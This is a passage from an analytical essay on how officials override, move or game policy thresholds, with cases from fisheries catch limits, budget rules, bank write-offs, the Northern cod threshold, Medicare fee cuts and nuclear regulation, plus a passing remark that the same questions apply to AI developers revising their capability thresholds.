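The committees have considerable independence of judgement and some power to act, because the ceiling they set applies whether or not the council agrees. They are less independent in their membership, since each council appoints its own committee, although the law requires members to be government employees, academics or independent experts with strong scientific credentials. The committees' data come partly from the boats' own catch reports.

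A council that cannot exceed the committee's figure has more reason to influence how the committee sets it. If the committee in the example had taken off 5 percent for uncertainty instead of 15, the ceiling would have risen to 9,500 tonnes and the council could legally have allowed a larger catch. The size of this deduction isn't a purely scientific matter, because federal guidelines let the council say how much risk of overfishing it will accept. The committee has even more discretion when scientists can't estimate the maximum sustainable yield, because it may then base its figure on past catches that seem sustainable. New science can also change the threshold itself, as it did for Canadian cod.

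Comparing US catch limits with scientific advice is a poor test of whether the ceiling works, because the law requires the two to match. Overfishing is a better measure, and it has become less common since 2006. But the amendment that created the ceiling also required annual limits for nearly all managed stocks and measures to take when boats exceed them, so the ceiling can't be credited with the whole decline. Congress imposed the ceiling on all eight councils, so the results aren't skewed by cautious councils choosing to adopt it, but there is also no council without a ceiling to compare them with.

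### Advice that ministers may exceed

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental body, gives British and EU ministers scientific advice on catches, but the ministers may set higher limits. Gilmour and Bell (2026), in *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK*, examined 79 limits for 2026 that the UK had agreed with the EU, Norway and other states. Of these, 31 followed the advice, 46 did not, and the remaining two could not be scored. The number that followed the advice had risen from 26 in 2021 to 36 in both 2024 and 2025, before falling to 31 for 2026.

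A limit can fail this assessment even if ministers set it at the recommended level. Of the 46 limits that failed, 26 were above the advice. The other 20 were at or below it but failed a second test, usually because total catches had exceeded the advice in at least two of the three most recent years with data. About two-thirds of the limits that could be scored were therefore at or below the advice.

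The fall from 36 to 31 is also weaker evidence of declining restraint than it appears. Two hake limits passed after failing the year before, and seven others went from pass to fail. Three of the seven were for ling and failed only because of past catches. Another three failed because of new clauses that let boats take a small part of their quota in a neighbouring area, amounting to about 5 tonnes of small-eyed ray and 36 tonnes of sole. Only the limit for megrim, a flatfish, failed because the agreed quotas themselves exceeded the advice.

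The pollack assessment shows what independent judgement can add. ICES advised that commercial boats and anglers together should take no more than 3,310 tonnes. Negotiators set aside 993 tonnes for anglers and gave the remaining 2,317 to commercial boats, so the total matched the advice. But anglers had recently been taking about 1,559 tonnes a year, and the negotiators assumed that new controls would cut this by more than a third. Gilmour and Bell failed both pollack limits because there was no evidence that the controls would achieve that cut.

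Ministers sometimes have a defensible reason to exceed the advice. Eagle (2025), then the British fisheries minister, told Parliament that the UK and the EU had set 18 limits above the headline advice. Some were only for bycatch, the fish that boats catch while pursuing other species. If scientists advise catching no cod, but boats can't catch haddock without netting some cod, following the advice could close the haddock fishery too. For cod on the northern shelf, ministers chose a limit that ICES expected would still let the stock grow, and they cited the fishery's social and economic importance. An American-style ceiling would rule out such exceptions unless the scientists' recommendation allowed for them.

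The EU reports a much better result for the limits it sets alone. In the Atlantic and in the Skagerrak and Kattegat, the straits between Denmark and its northern neighbours, 81 percent of the 2026 limits followed advice based on maximum sustainable yield, according to the European Commission's *Fisheries ministers agree on fishing opportunities for 2026* (2025). This is not directly comparable with the British figure of 39 percent, for several reasons:

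- The EU figure covers stocks that the EU manages alone, while every limit in the British assessment came out of negotiations with other governments.
- The British assessment includes 20 limits based on the precautionary advice that ICES gives when data are scarce, and only three of those passed. Of the 59 based on maximum sustainable yield, 28 passed, or 47 percent.
- The British assessors also failed limits because of past catches, whereas the EU figure describes only the level at which ministers set the limits.
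- The Commission measured ministers' decisions against advice "as proposed by the Commission", so it was scoring the response to its own proposal.

The EU figure also leaves out the Mediterranean, where the Commission refused to support the ministers' compromise because it thought the permitted fishing effort was inconsistent with the management plan. The need to bargain with other governments is a more plausible cause of the gap than a difference in the scientists' independence, which is an unlikely explanation because ICES advises both the UK and the EU.

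### Budget watchdogs

Many European countries have an independent fiscal watchdog, a public body that checks the government's forecasts and comments on whether its budget meets the rules. These bodies can usually criticize a budget but not block it. Countries that had a watchdog before 2011 averaged about 20 percentage points higher on the EU compliance scores for 1998 to 2021 than countries that created one later. That difference is equivalent to meeting almost one more of the four rules each year.

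The watchdogs may not have caused the difference. Countries that set one up early did so by choice, and their voters may already have disliked debt. Sweden has one of the highest scores, but nine of the years behind that score came before its Fiscal Policy Council was set up in 2007.

In 2011 an EU reform made independent scrutiny part of the budget rules for all members, including governments that had shown less interest in it. If watchdogs themselves improve compliance, the compliance gap between these governments and the others should have narrowed as the newer watchdogs gained experience. If the gap reflects a national preference for frugality, it should have persisted. A single average for the whole period can't distinguish between the two. A narrowing gap wouldn't by itself show that watchdogs improved compliance, because many of the weaker performers were also under pressure from financial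 markets and EU deficit procedures to cut their deficits.

### Certifying that Pakistan had no bomb

Under the Pressler Amendment, by contrast, the president decided whether the threshold had been crossed and had strong reasons to find that it had not. Congress passed the amendment in 1985, when the United States was sending weapons through Pakistan to fighters resisting the Soviet army in Afghanistan. American officials also suspected that Pakistan was developing a nuclear bomb. Aid and military sales had to stop unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its acquiring one.

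Presidents Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush issued the certificate every year until 1990, when Bush declined and the aid stopped. One explanation is that Washington had less to lose by stopping aid, since it no longer needed Pakistan's help as much after Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. Another is that Pakistan's programme had advanced so far that the president could no longer credibly sign. The two changes came so close together that the timing alone can't show which mattered more.

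The president depended on intelligence agencies for data, but he appointed their heads and only he could sign the certificate. The word "possess" gave him more discretion, because a country that has made all the parts of a bomb but not assembled them arguably does not possess one. An independent panel applying the same wording might also have certified Pakistan for several years, but it would have had less reason to prefer the narrow reading, and Congress could have trusted its answer more.

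The required response was much less flexible than the determination. Without a certificate, the president could not simply decide to continue the aid. British fisheries work the opposite way. Scientists are free to find that a limit is too high, but ministers decide how to respond.

### The Credit Suisse bonds

An authority may also act as though a trigger has fired when its conditions have not been met. In March 2023 the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take over a failing rival bank, Credit Suisse. As part of the rescue, the financial supervisor, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off bonds with a face value of about 16.5 billion francs. These Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds counted towards the bank's capital because investors had agreed to lose their money under stated conditions.

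One of those conditions was a fall in the bank's capital ratio below a set level, which did not happen. A broader trigger, called a viability event, could apply if a write-off was necessary to prevent insolvency or if the bank received public support to improve its capital. But CDBF's *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law*, a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking law, reports that Credit Suisse said in an email on the afternoon of March 19 that the terms did not allow a write-off. That day, the government added a provision to an emergency ordinance authorizing FINMA to order a write-off, and FINMA did so immediately.

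About 3,000 investors appealed, and in October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court revoked the write-off order (see its *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). The judges found that the viability event had not occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the public support had given it cash to meet withdrawals rather than more capital. They also found that the order had no adequate legal basis and that the emergency provision was unconstitutional. They did not decide whether investors should get their bonds back.

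CDBF argues that this reasoning relied too heavily on the official ratios. Depositors were withdrawing money because they expected further losses, and the authorities believed the bank could not survive the weekend without a massive injection of capital. UBS provided that capital through a merger it might not have accepted without the write-off. As at Silicon Valley Bank, a sound capital ratio did not mean the bank was safe. But investors had bought the bonds on stated terms, which offer little protection if an authority can add new grounds for a write-off whenever it wants one.

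FINMA was independent of Credit Suisse and had the power to act, but it was also helping to arrange the rescue. According to CDBF, keeping the bonds would have meant either losing the merger or giving UBS a larger state guarantee. The judges had no such stake, but they ruled two and a half years later, after UBS had taken over the bank. CDBF doubts that anyone can now revive the bonds. Compensation would also be difficult to calculate, because the bonds were trading at around 30 percent of face value before the rescue and might have become worthless without it.

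Swissinfo's *FINMA appeals decision on Credit Suisse AT1 bonds* reported that FINMA appealed to the Federal Supreme Court. The lower court suspended the other bond cases until that appeal is decided. The Supreme Court has since supported the authorities in two related disputes. *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (Feller and Frey, 2026) describes a decision that upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue. In October 2026 the court also upheld the government's cancellation of Credit Suisse bonuses, finding that the lower court had read the law too narrowly. The bond case was still pending on October 22, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). The bonus ruling may help FINMA defend its emergency powers, but it does not settle whether the bonds' own trigger had fired.

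## Moving or gaming the threshold

An independent judge can only compare the indicator with the threshold in force. People who want to avoid the required response can therefore try to change the threshold, or keep the indicator just on the safe side of it, without openly overriding the trigger. But some threshold changes are honest corrections, like the one for silt in the town's reservoir, and it can be hard to tell these from changes made to avoid the response.

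### Northern cod

The cod off Newfoundland and Labrador once supported one of the world's largest fisheries, with a peak catch of 810,000 tonnes in 1968. The stock collapsed in the early 1990s, and in 1992 the Canadian government declared a moratorium on commercial fishing. In most later years, small inshore boats could still take a limited amount (12,999 tonnes a year from 2021 to 2023).

Canada sorts fish stocks into critical, cautious and healthy zones. In the critical zone, managers are supposed to keep catches as low as possible and allow no preventable decline, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Evaluation of the Biomass Limit Reference Point for Northern Cod* (2019). In 2010 the department's scientists set the threshold for leaving that zone at the average spawning stock (the total weight of mature fish) in the 1980s, the last time the cod had produced a moderate number of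 young. Memorial University's chronology, *Management of the Northern Cod Fishery*, puts the threshold at 851,000 tonnes.

Fisheries managers asked for a review of the threshold in 2019, and the reviewers kept it. They had seen an early version of a model that went further back, but thought it needed more work and said they would look again once it was ready. They also cited guidance that such a threshold should generally not be lowered unless scientists understand the change in the stock's productivity well and believe it is irreversible.

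The second review took place in October 2023. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024), the finished model began in 1954 instead of 1983 and included surveys of young cod and data on capelin, the small fish that cod eat. The longer record let scientists estimate how many young a given spawning stock produces, which they used to estimate the stock size that would support the maximum sustainable yield. The reviewers set the new threshold at 40 percent of that size.

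The new model estimated slightly less cod for 2021 than the old one, 368,000 tonnes rather than 411,000. But the stock went from 52 percent of the threshold to 116 percent, which implies that the threshold fell from about 790,000 tonnes to 317,000. The department attributed the stock's change in status to the lower threshold, not to a higher estimate of the stock.

### The case for and against the lower threshold

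Supporters of the revision can point to its longer record and to its method, which Canada commonly uses for other stocks, whereas the old threshold was the average of one decade. Outsiders also took part in the review, including university scientists, the fishers' union and Oceans North, a conservation group. Oceans North's adviser attended and, in the group's *New Science for Depleted Northern Cod Stock Highlights Importance of Evidence-based Management* (2023), supported updating models in line with the data.

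The department's own modeller had recommended a different threshold in *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model* (Regular, 2025). He preferred one still based on the production of young fish because it was more stable. When he varied the assumptions about natural deaths, his threshold changed by 48,000 tonnes, while the reviewers' threshold changed by about 260,000. The reviewers preferred theirs because it also accounts for how long the young fish survive and how much they grow.

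Another weakness of the chosen threshold is that it falls when more cod die of natural causes, because the model then estimates a smaller sustainable stock. As a result, the same number of fish looks healthier when conditions are worse.

George Rose, a scientist who has studied cod for decades, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans (*Evidence*, 2024) that the stock had not grown into the cautious zone. He argued that if the stock had really been out of danger since 2016, as the new threshold implied, it should have produced at least one or two normal generations of young by the time he testified. The department estimated that the number of newly hatched cod had been about 80 percent of the pre-collapse level. Rose distrusted a threshold based on fish that young and wanted evidence that the stock could support a productive fishery.

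The department was preparing a rebuilding plan, which the law required for stocks below the threshold. According to The Independent's *DFO ‘rolling the dice’ with cod fishery announcement, says scientist*, an updated plan had been due by April 2024, but reclassifying the stock removed that requirement.

### Reopening the fishery

The first full assessment with the new threshold gave little reason to raise catches. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) found that the stock had not grown since 2016. The chance of a decline by 2027 was 62 percent with no fishing and 71 percent if catches doubled. Oceana Canada (2024), another conservation group, pointed out that federal guidelines require more than 75 percent certainty that a stock will stay above the threshold. The chance of falling below it within a year was 31 percent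 even with no fishing, so no catch could have met that standard.

Officials advised the minister, Diane Lebouthillier, to keep the small inshore fishery and its limit of about 13,000 tonnes, according to a memo quoted in *Canada's fisheries minister ignored staff cod advice, court documents reveal* (Dean-Simmons, 2024). A briefing note advised against larger quotas and offshore vessels but assured her that reopening would be consistent with the Fisheries Act, according to Saving Seafood's (2024) summary of a CBC report. National Fisherman's *Minister ignored DFO advice by opening cod fishery* reported that her political advisers argued reopening would be "politically a victory".

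On June 26, 2024, Lebouthillier ended the moratorium after 32 years, set a Canadian quota of 18,000 tonnes and gave 6 percent of it to offshore vessels. The Government of Canada (2024) justified the change by noting that the stock had been in the cautious zone since 2016 and that it already managed other stocks in that zone as commercial fisheries. It could not have given this reason under the old threshold. The fishers' union, which objected mainly to the offshore vessels, went to court to stop the reopening and lost.

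Quotas have since more than tripled. The table shows each assessment's implied threshold, which is the estimated stock divided by the published ratio of stock to threshold.

| Assessment | Spawning stock (tonnes) | Ratio to threshold | Implied threshold (tonnes) | Next quota (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, old threshold | 411,000 | 0.52 | 790,000 | 12,999 |
| October 2023 review, for 2021 | 368,000 | 1.16 | 317,000 | None set |
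| March 2024 | 342,000 | 1.24 | 276,000 | 18,000 |
| March 2025 | 524,000 | 2.02 | 259,000 | 38,000 |
| March 2026 | 542,000 | 2.28 | 238,000 | 59,000 |

Much of the apparent jump between 2024 and 2025 was a correction. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) raised the estimate for 2024 from 342,000 to 444,000 tonnes. A year later, scientists removed recent tagging data that conflicted with other evidence, and the estimate for 2025 fell from 524,000 to 449,000 tonnes.

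The stock seems to have grown since then. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that it grew by 60 percent between 2024 and 2026, as capelin became more plentiful and fewer cod died of natural causes. The assessment gives a 70 percent chance that the stock is in the healthy zone. The fishers' union welcomed the finding, but Oceans North (2026) wanted catches held steady until the growth had lasted longer.

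This growth makes the reopening look less reckless than it did in 2024, but it does not show that the new threshold was right, because better feeding conditions would have helped the cod under either threshold. The 2026 assessment also notes that the stock's status has tended to improve more than the increase in fish can explain. Managers set the boundary of the healthy zone at twice the critical threshold, so it falls whenever that threshold does. Officials now classify the stock as healthy, although it is about 30 percent below the old critical threshold.

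### The central banks' unemployment thresholds

In December 2012 the US Federal Reserve said it would keep its interest rate near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5 percent, provided that inflation stayed under control. The Bank of England made a similar promise in August 2013, with a threshold of 7 percent. Both banks said at the time that crossing the threshold would end the promise and leave them to decide what to do next, rather than automatically trigger a rate rise.

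Unemployment fell much faster than either bank expected. The Bank of England had expected the rate to take about three years to reach 7 percent, but by January 2014 the published rate was 7.1 percent. Wages were still growing slowly, so the banks doubted that the fall meant the economy had recovered. In February, the Bank of England replaced its threshold with a broader judgment about spare capacity. The Federal Reserve dropped its threshold in March, when US unemployment was 6.7 percent, and said it would consider a wide range of information instead.

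Neither bank broke its promise, although the timing looks bad. The Federal Reserve first raised rates in December 2015, with unemployment around 5 percent, and the Bank of England waited until November 2017. Dropping the threshold mainly helped keep people from expecting an immediate rise in rates. But Narayana Kocherlakota, a member of the Federal Reserve's committee, voted against the new wording because he thought it weakened the bank's commitment to bring inflation back up to 2 percent. Dropping the threshold also gave the public reason to wonder how long the next one a central bank announces will last.

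### The US Covid-19 measure

On February 25, 2022, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed how it decided where to recommend masks. It had recommended them indoors wherever transmission was substantial or high, which could mean as few as 50 new cases a week per 100,000 people. The new measure gave most weight to hospital admissions and the share of beds occupied by Covid-19 patients, and the CDC now recommended masks for everyone only in counties at the highest level. The change immediately cut the share of counties where this advice applied from more than nine in ten to fewer than four in ten. A county with 190 weekly cases per 100,000 and few Covid-19 patients in hospital moved from the highest category to the lowest.

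The CDC had a good reason to shift from case counts toward hospital measures. Vaccines and earlier infections had made the average case less dangerous, and many people were testing at home without reporting the result, so case counts had become a poor guide to severe illness. But people enter hospital a week or more after infection, so the new measure gave a later warning. The change also looked like a concession to the several states that had already announced an end to their mask rules. Still, the new measure returned many counties to the highest level during a new wave that summer.

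### A test for a fair revision

A disguised override always loosens the rule, while new evidence could point either way. Suppose that a share h of the bodies that revise thresholds do so honestly, and that honest revisions are equally likely to tighten or loosen a rule. If a body has loosened its rule n times in a row, the chance that it is honest is

h(½)ⁿ / [h(½)ⁿ + 1 − h]

If 80 percent of bodies are honest, a single loosening lowers the chance that a given body is honest to 67 percent, which isn't enough to condemn it. Three in a row lower the chance to 33 percent. The formula assumes that each revision is a separate decision, so applying it to the cod scientists would be unfair. The later falls in their threshold came from updating one model with new data, not from repeated decisions to relax the rule.

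Since the direction of a change proves little by itself, outsiders also need to ask four questions:

- Who proposed it? A revision deserves more trust if it comes from someone who does not gain by avoiding the response.
- When did they propose it? The best time is when the indicator is far from the threshold, or on a date fixed in advance.
- Who reviewed it? The reviewers should be able to refuse, and outsiders should see the evidence before the change takes effect.
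- Would they have made the same change if it had tightened the rule? Nobody can observe this directly, but a body that has tightened a threshold before, or has refused to loosen one, is more believable.

The new cod model does well on these questions, because scientists had said in 2019 that they would revisit the model, and that year's reviewers had refused to change the threshold. The choice of the new threshold is more doubtful, because the department's own modeller had warned that it was unstable and a costly legal duty depended on the result. The reviewers can reply that they used the whole record since 1954, not just the poor recent years. Raising the quota within nine months is the hardest decision to defend, because officials had recommended keeping the old catch, which would have allowed time to see whether the threshold stabilised.

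The central banks do badly on timing and review, since the same committees that had made the promises revised them just before they expired. But the revisions didn't free them from an obligation, because the threshold never required them to raise rates. The CDC had good evidence but changed its measure at a moment that invited suspicion. It could have reduced that suspicion by announcing the change in advance and publishing results under both the old and new measures for a few months. The same questions apply to AI developers that rewrite their own capability thresholds.

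### Stopping just short of the line

When officials can't move a threshold, they can still adjust their behaviour or their accounts to it, as Goodhart's law would predict. Since 2011 the EU has treated a country as broadly compliant with its structural balance and expenditure rules if it misses the required adjustment by no more than 0.5 percent of GDP. Among countries that missed the adjustment, the average shortfall moved towards 0.5 percent between 2011 and 2019. This suggests governments came to treat the tolerance as part of the limit. However, these countries had previously missed by more, and many were under pressure from EU deficit procedures, so some of the movement was an improvement.

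A similar pattern appears at the 3 percent deficit limit. Caselli and Wingender, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated how European deficits would have been distributed without the limit. They found that the limit drew budgets towards 3 percent from both sides, with fewer very large deficits but also fewer surpluses. Halac and Yared's model produces this kind of bunching even when the rule works as intended, so it doesn't prove that anyone cheated. The fall in surpluses is more worrying, because it suggests that some governments treated the limit as a target.

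Creative accounting is a different matter. A government's debt changes according to

change in debt = deficit + stock-flow adjustment

where the last term covers borrowing that does not count towards the deficit, such as money to buy shares in a company. Suppose a government borrows 4 percent of GDP and gives a quarter of it to a failing state railway. If it records that payment as a purchase of shares, it reports a deficit of 3 percent, although its debt has grown by 4. Such adjustments are often legitimate, but von Hagen and Wolff (2006) found that EU governments used them to make their deficits look smaller after the budget rules took effect, especially when a weak economy pushed deficits up. Checking the deficit against the growth of debt makes this harder to hide.

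### China's circuit breaker

A threshold can also change behaviour without anyone trying to cheat. On January 4, 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock market. A 5 percent move in the main index would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move would close the market for the day. The index hit both limits that day and again on January 7, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the system that evening, after four trading days.

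Critics blamed a magnet effect, in which investors who expect a halt may sell early for fear of being unable to sell later, which pushes prices closer to the threshold. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues show how this can happen in a model where investors disagree about a share's value. In the model, prices become more volatile as they approach the threshold, and the market is more likely to reach it than it would be without a halt.

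Two days of trading are too few to show how much of the fall the circuit breaker caused. Investors were already worried about a weaker currency and the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, and prices fell much further in January after the regulator had suspended the system. In the United States, the circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, and a working group that the exchanges set up found no significant magnet effect. The first American threshold is 7 percent and the next is 13, so prices can fall much further after the first halt before trading stops again. In China the gap was only two percentage points, and on January 7 the index fell that far within minutes.

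## What the required response costs

Officials who can't move a threshold or stay just short of it must either carry out the required response or override the trigger. Most proposals for stronger triggers focus on the penalty, the judge or the indicator. If the cost of the response (C in the compliance condition) varies much more than these do, it may explain overrides better than the rule's design does. The US Congress is a test case because it has often written automatic cuts into law and then had to decide whether to let them take effect.

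### Medicare's payment formula

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays doctors a fixed fee for each service. Fixed fees don't limit how many services doctors provide, so in 1997 Congress added a formula called the sustainable growth rate. The indicator was Medicare's total spending on doctors' services since April 1996. The threshold was a target that rose with doctors' fees, patient numbers and economic growth. If spending exceeded the target, the formula reduced all fees in later years until Medicare had recovered the excess.

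The first cut to Medicare physician fees took effect in 2002 and was 4.8 percent, according to *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System* (2014), from the Congressional Research Service (CRS). The basic payment rate fell more, by 5.4 percent (CRS 2003). The SGR formula required another cut of 4.4 percent in 2003, but Congress raised fees instead and blocked every later cut.

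The 2003 cut was smaller than the one Congress had just accepted, but the two together would have left fees about 9 percent below their 2001 level. Doctors could also see that more cuts were coming, because the formula limited its main adjustment to 7 percent a year and left the rest of the excess for later years. Without that cap, the adjustment would have been 13.1 percent in 2003, according to the *Review of CMS's estimate of the payment update for physician services* (2002) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

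Each override made the next one more likely. Congress did not raise the spending target, so the excess kept growing. From 2006, several of its laws also required officials to calculate the next cut as if the override had never happened. The table shows the formula's fee, calculated from the cuts that CRS lists, with the 2006 fee set at 100.

| Date | Fee doctors were receiving | Fee under the formula | Cut due | Fee Congress set |
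|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | 100 | 95 | 5.0% | 100 |
| January 2008 | 100 | 90 | 10.1% | 100.5 |
| July 2008 | 100.5 | 90 | 10.6% | 100.5 |
| January 2010 | 101.6 | 80 | 21.3% | 101.6 |

The formula was asking for only about 5 or 6 percent more each year, but the unpaid cuts accumulated. If a formula reduces fees by a share d each year and Congress blocks the cuts, the cut due in year n is

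1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

With d at 5 percent, if Congress blocks every cut, the cut due grows from 5 percent in the first year to 14 percent in the third and 23 percent in the fifth. Suppose Congress would accept any cut up to 7 percent. It could then comply every year from the first. But if it blocks a single cut, perhaps because of an election, the next one is almost 10 percent, which is above its limit. It will then block every later cut, even though its limit hasn't changed.

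By 2010 Congress needed five laws to hold off the cut for one year, and it passed three of them after the previous reprieve had expired. Repeal was difficult because official budget estimates assume that current law will take effect. The future cuts therefore counted as savings, which made abolishing the formula look expensive. In February 2013 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that freezing fees for ten years would cost $138 billion, over $100 billion less than it had estimated six months earlier. The estimate fell mainly because spending on doctors had slowed. Congress replaced the formula with fixed updates in 2015 (American Medical Association, *History of Medicare Conversion Factor Under the SGR*).

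The overrides made the cut due grow from 4 percent to 21 percent, but people who blame the measure have a good case here too, because the formula's faults help explain why Congress stopped defending it. MedPAC recommended repeal as early as March 2002, before Congress had blocked any cut. Doctors complained that the government had underestimated economic growth and the number of patients, and Medicare's own administrator called the formula "flawed", according to KFF Health News' *Medicare Physician Payments To Decline 4.4% Beginning March 1*. A doctor who ordered fewer tests also got the same cut as one who ordered more.

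The formula may still have restrained spending. The increases that Congress allowed from 2003 to 2014 totaled only about 9 percent. Doctors facing a one-fifth cut had reason to welcome a freeze, so a count of overrides may understate the formula's effect.

### Cuts designed to be unbearable

Congress meant some automatic cuts to be too painful to use. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set falling limits for the federal deficit, from $171.9 billion in fiscal 1986 to zero in 1991. If the projected deficit was too high, the president had to order a sequester, an automatic cut divided equally between defence and other programmes. Richard Kogan, a congressional aide who worked on the bill, told KERA News (2013) that its drafters had designed "a Doomsday machine". They hoped the threat would force Congress and the president to agree on something better.

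This approach uses the required response as the penalty. But the legislators who are supposed to fear the cut can also cancel it, and the more it would hurt, the more reason they have to do so.

The act originally let the comptroller general, who heads GAO, determine the size of the cut. In July 1986 the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* that an official of the legislative branch could not compel the president to act. Congress restored the mechanism in 1987 by having the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the president, determine the cut instead. The same law raised the deficit limit for fiscal 1988 from $108 billion to $144 billion and moved the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993, according to CRS's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011).

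Keith (2004), in *Budget Sequesters*, traces what happened to each cut. The first, $11.7 billion for fiscal 1986, was the most the act allowed that year and took full effect. The cut for 1988 would have saved $20 billion, but a budget agreement replaced it after two months. Congress reduced the cut for 1990 from $16.1 billion to about $4.6 billion. Only the smallest cut took full effect, which fits the cost explanation, although three cases can't establish it. The 1988 cut was also a partial success, since its designers had wanted a negotiated agreement. But in those three years the deficit exceeded its target by about $60 billion on average.

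In 1990 Congress replaced the deficit targets with limits on annual spending and a pay-as-you-go rule, which required it to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefits. The following year it accidentally went slightly over a spending limit. Congress did not reverse the resulting cut, which took $13 from every million dollars in the affected accounts and saved $1.4 million in total.

Congress let the pay-as-you-go rule lapse in 2002 and passed a new version in 2010. OMB now records new laws' average yearly budgetary effect on two scorecards, one covering five years and the other ten. If either shows a net cost for the coming budget year, the president must order cuts large enough to eliminate it, which no president has ever had to do. According to CRS's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026), Congress excluded or removed about $12 trillion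 from the five-year scorecard between 2010 and 2025.

The latest cut was probably impossible to carry out. In August 2025 CBO (2025) estimated that the president would have to cut $415 billion from spending in fiscal 2026. The law limits the cut to Medicare to 4 percent, or $45 billion, leaving $370 billion to come from other programmes, most of which are exempt. A separate set of automatic cuts with similar exemptions applied that year to only about $173 billion of spending outside Medicare and a few other health programmes. Eliminating all of that spending would have saved less than half of the $370 billion.

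By the end of 2025 the five-year scorecard showed a cost of $529 billion a year. But in November, Congress had ended a government shutdown with a law that also set both scorecards to zero when the session closed. OMB therefore concluded in its *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) that no cut was due. Maya MacGuineas, whose group campaigns for lower deficits, objected that Congress could have replaced the cuts with other savings (see the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO*).

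### Davis-Besse

Legislators can openly say that a cut would do too much harm. Safety regulators are supposed to put safety first, so it is harder to tell how much the cost of a response influences them. In August 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was worried about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. If a crack ran far enough around a nozzle, the nozzle could shoot out and let cooling water escape. The NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect by December 31 or explain why it was safe to wait.

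FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002 to shut the plant down. On November 21, 2001, NRC staff sent the commissioners a draft order to shut it down by the end of the year. Eight days later the responsible director accepted a shutdown on February 16, with extra precautions, and the NRC never issued the order. In March, FirstEnergy found severe corrosion in the reactor's lid. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called it the most serious safety issue for the country's commercial nuclear industry since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

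The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the owner. The inspector general also found that the staff seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, when the proper test was reasonable assurance that it was safe.

In Meserve (2003), *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, the commission's chairman replied that the commissioners unanimously rejected four of the five findings. They accepted part of the fifth, that staff should have documented their reasons sooner and made sure they understood the precautions. Meserve argued that the NRC considers costs only once it is satisfied about safety. The expert staff had agreed unanimously that no significant safety concern ruled out the delay, and the cracks turned out to be within the range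 they had predicted. Nobody at the NRC had known about the corrosion. The original request had allowed for later inspections, so by the commission's account the delay was not an override.

Both accounts may be partly right. The safety analysis explains why the staff thought they could allow a delay, but the main reason to want one was the cost of closing early. The NRC's defence depends on whether the plant passed the safety test. GAO wrote in a draft of its report that the NRC's own risk estimate exceeded the levels it generally accepted, and NRC (2004) called that statement factually incorrect. The corrosion does not prove that the staff misjudged the cracks, though a December inspection would probably have found the corrosion sooner.

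### A zero catch for cod

In September 2025, ICES advised ministers to allow no cod catch in 2026 on the northern shelf, which includes the North Sea. The stock has three parts that mix at sea, and ICES warned that any catch would push the southern part below its critical level. The UK, the EU and Norway instead agreed on a limit of 14,034 tonnes. That was still a 44 percent cut, according to *North Sea cod quota negotiations ignore scientific advice for zero catch* (2025).

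The Shetland Fishermen's Association said the cut would take more than £16 million out of the islands' economy. *Economic outcomes of annual negotiations for UK fishing opportunities in 2026* (2026), from Defra, the British ministry responsible for fisheries, valued the lost North Sea cod quota at £14 million for the whole country. Defra multiplied the lost tonnage by the price at the dock, while the association estimated the effect on Shetland's economy and had an interest in a high figure.

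Neither figure measures what a zero limit would have cost. If the UK's North Sea cod quota fell by the same 44 percent, the remaining cod catch would have been worth about £18 million. A zero limit would also have affected fisheries that catch cod as bycatch. Defra valued the increase in the UK's North Sea whiting quota alone at £36 million, and a strict ban on catching cod could have kept boats from using much of it. The Scottish Fishermen's Federation said its members had expected to tie up their boats for much of the year.

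Ministers therefore accepted a substantial loss but refused a much larger one. They didn't ignore the advice, but their response may not help the fish much if ICES is right about the southern cod. In October 2026 ICES again advised a zero catch (Cahill, *Scientists again advise zero cod catch in UK waters*, 2026). Norway's marine research institute said two of the three parts of the stock were now below the critical level (Havforskningsinstituttet, *Gjev todelt kvoteråd om nordsjøtorsk også i år*, 2026).

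### South Korea's missing step

South Korea had five levels of Covid-19 restrictions in late 2020. The main criterion for the highest, Level 3, was a weekly average of 800 to 1,000 or more new domestic cases a day. The average from December 20 to 26 was 1,017 (Choi, *COVID-19 Central Disaster and Safety Countermeasures Headquarters Discussed at Meeting on 27th*). The government kept the Seoul region at Level 2.5 and the rest of the country at Level 2. It could also consider hospital capacity and other factors, so the threshold didn't strictly require Level 3.

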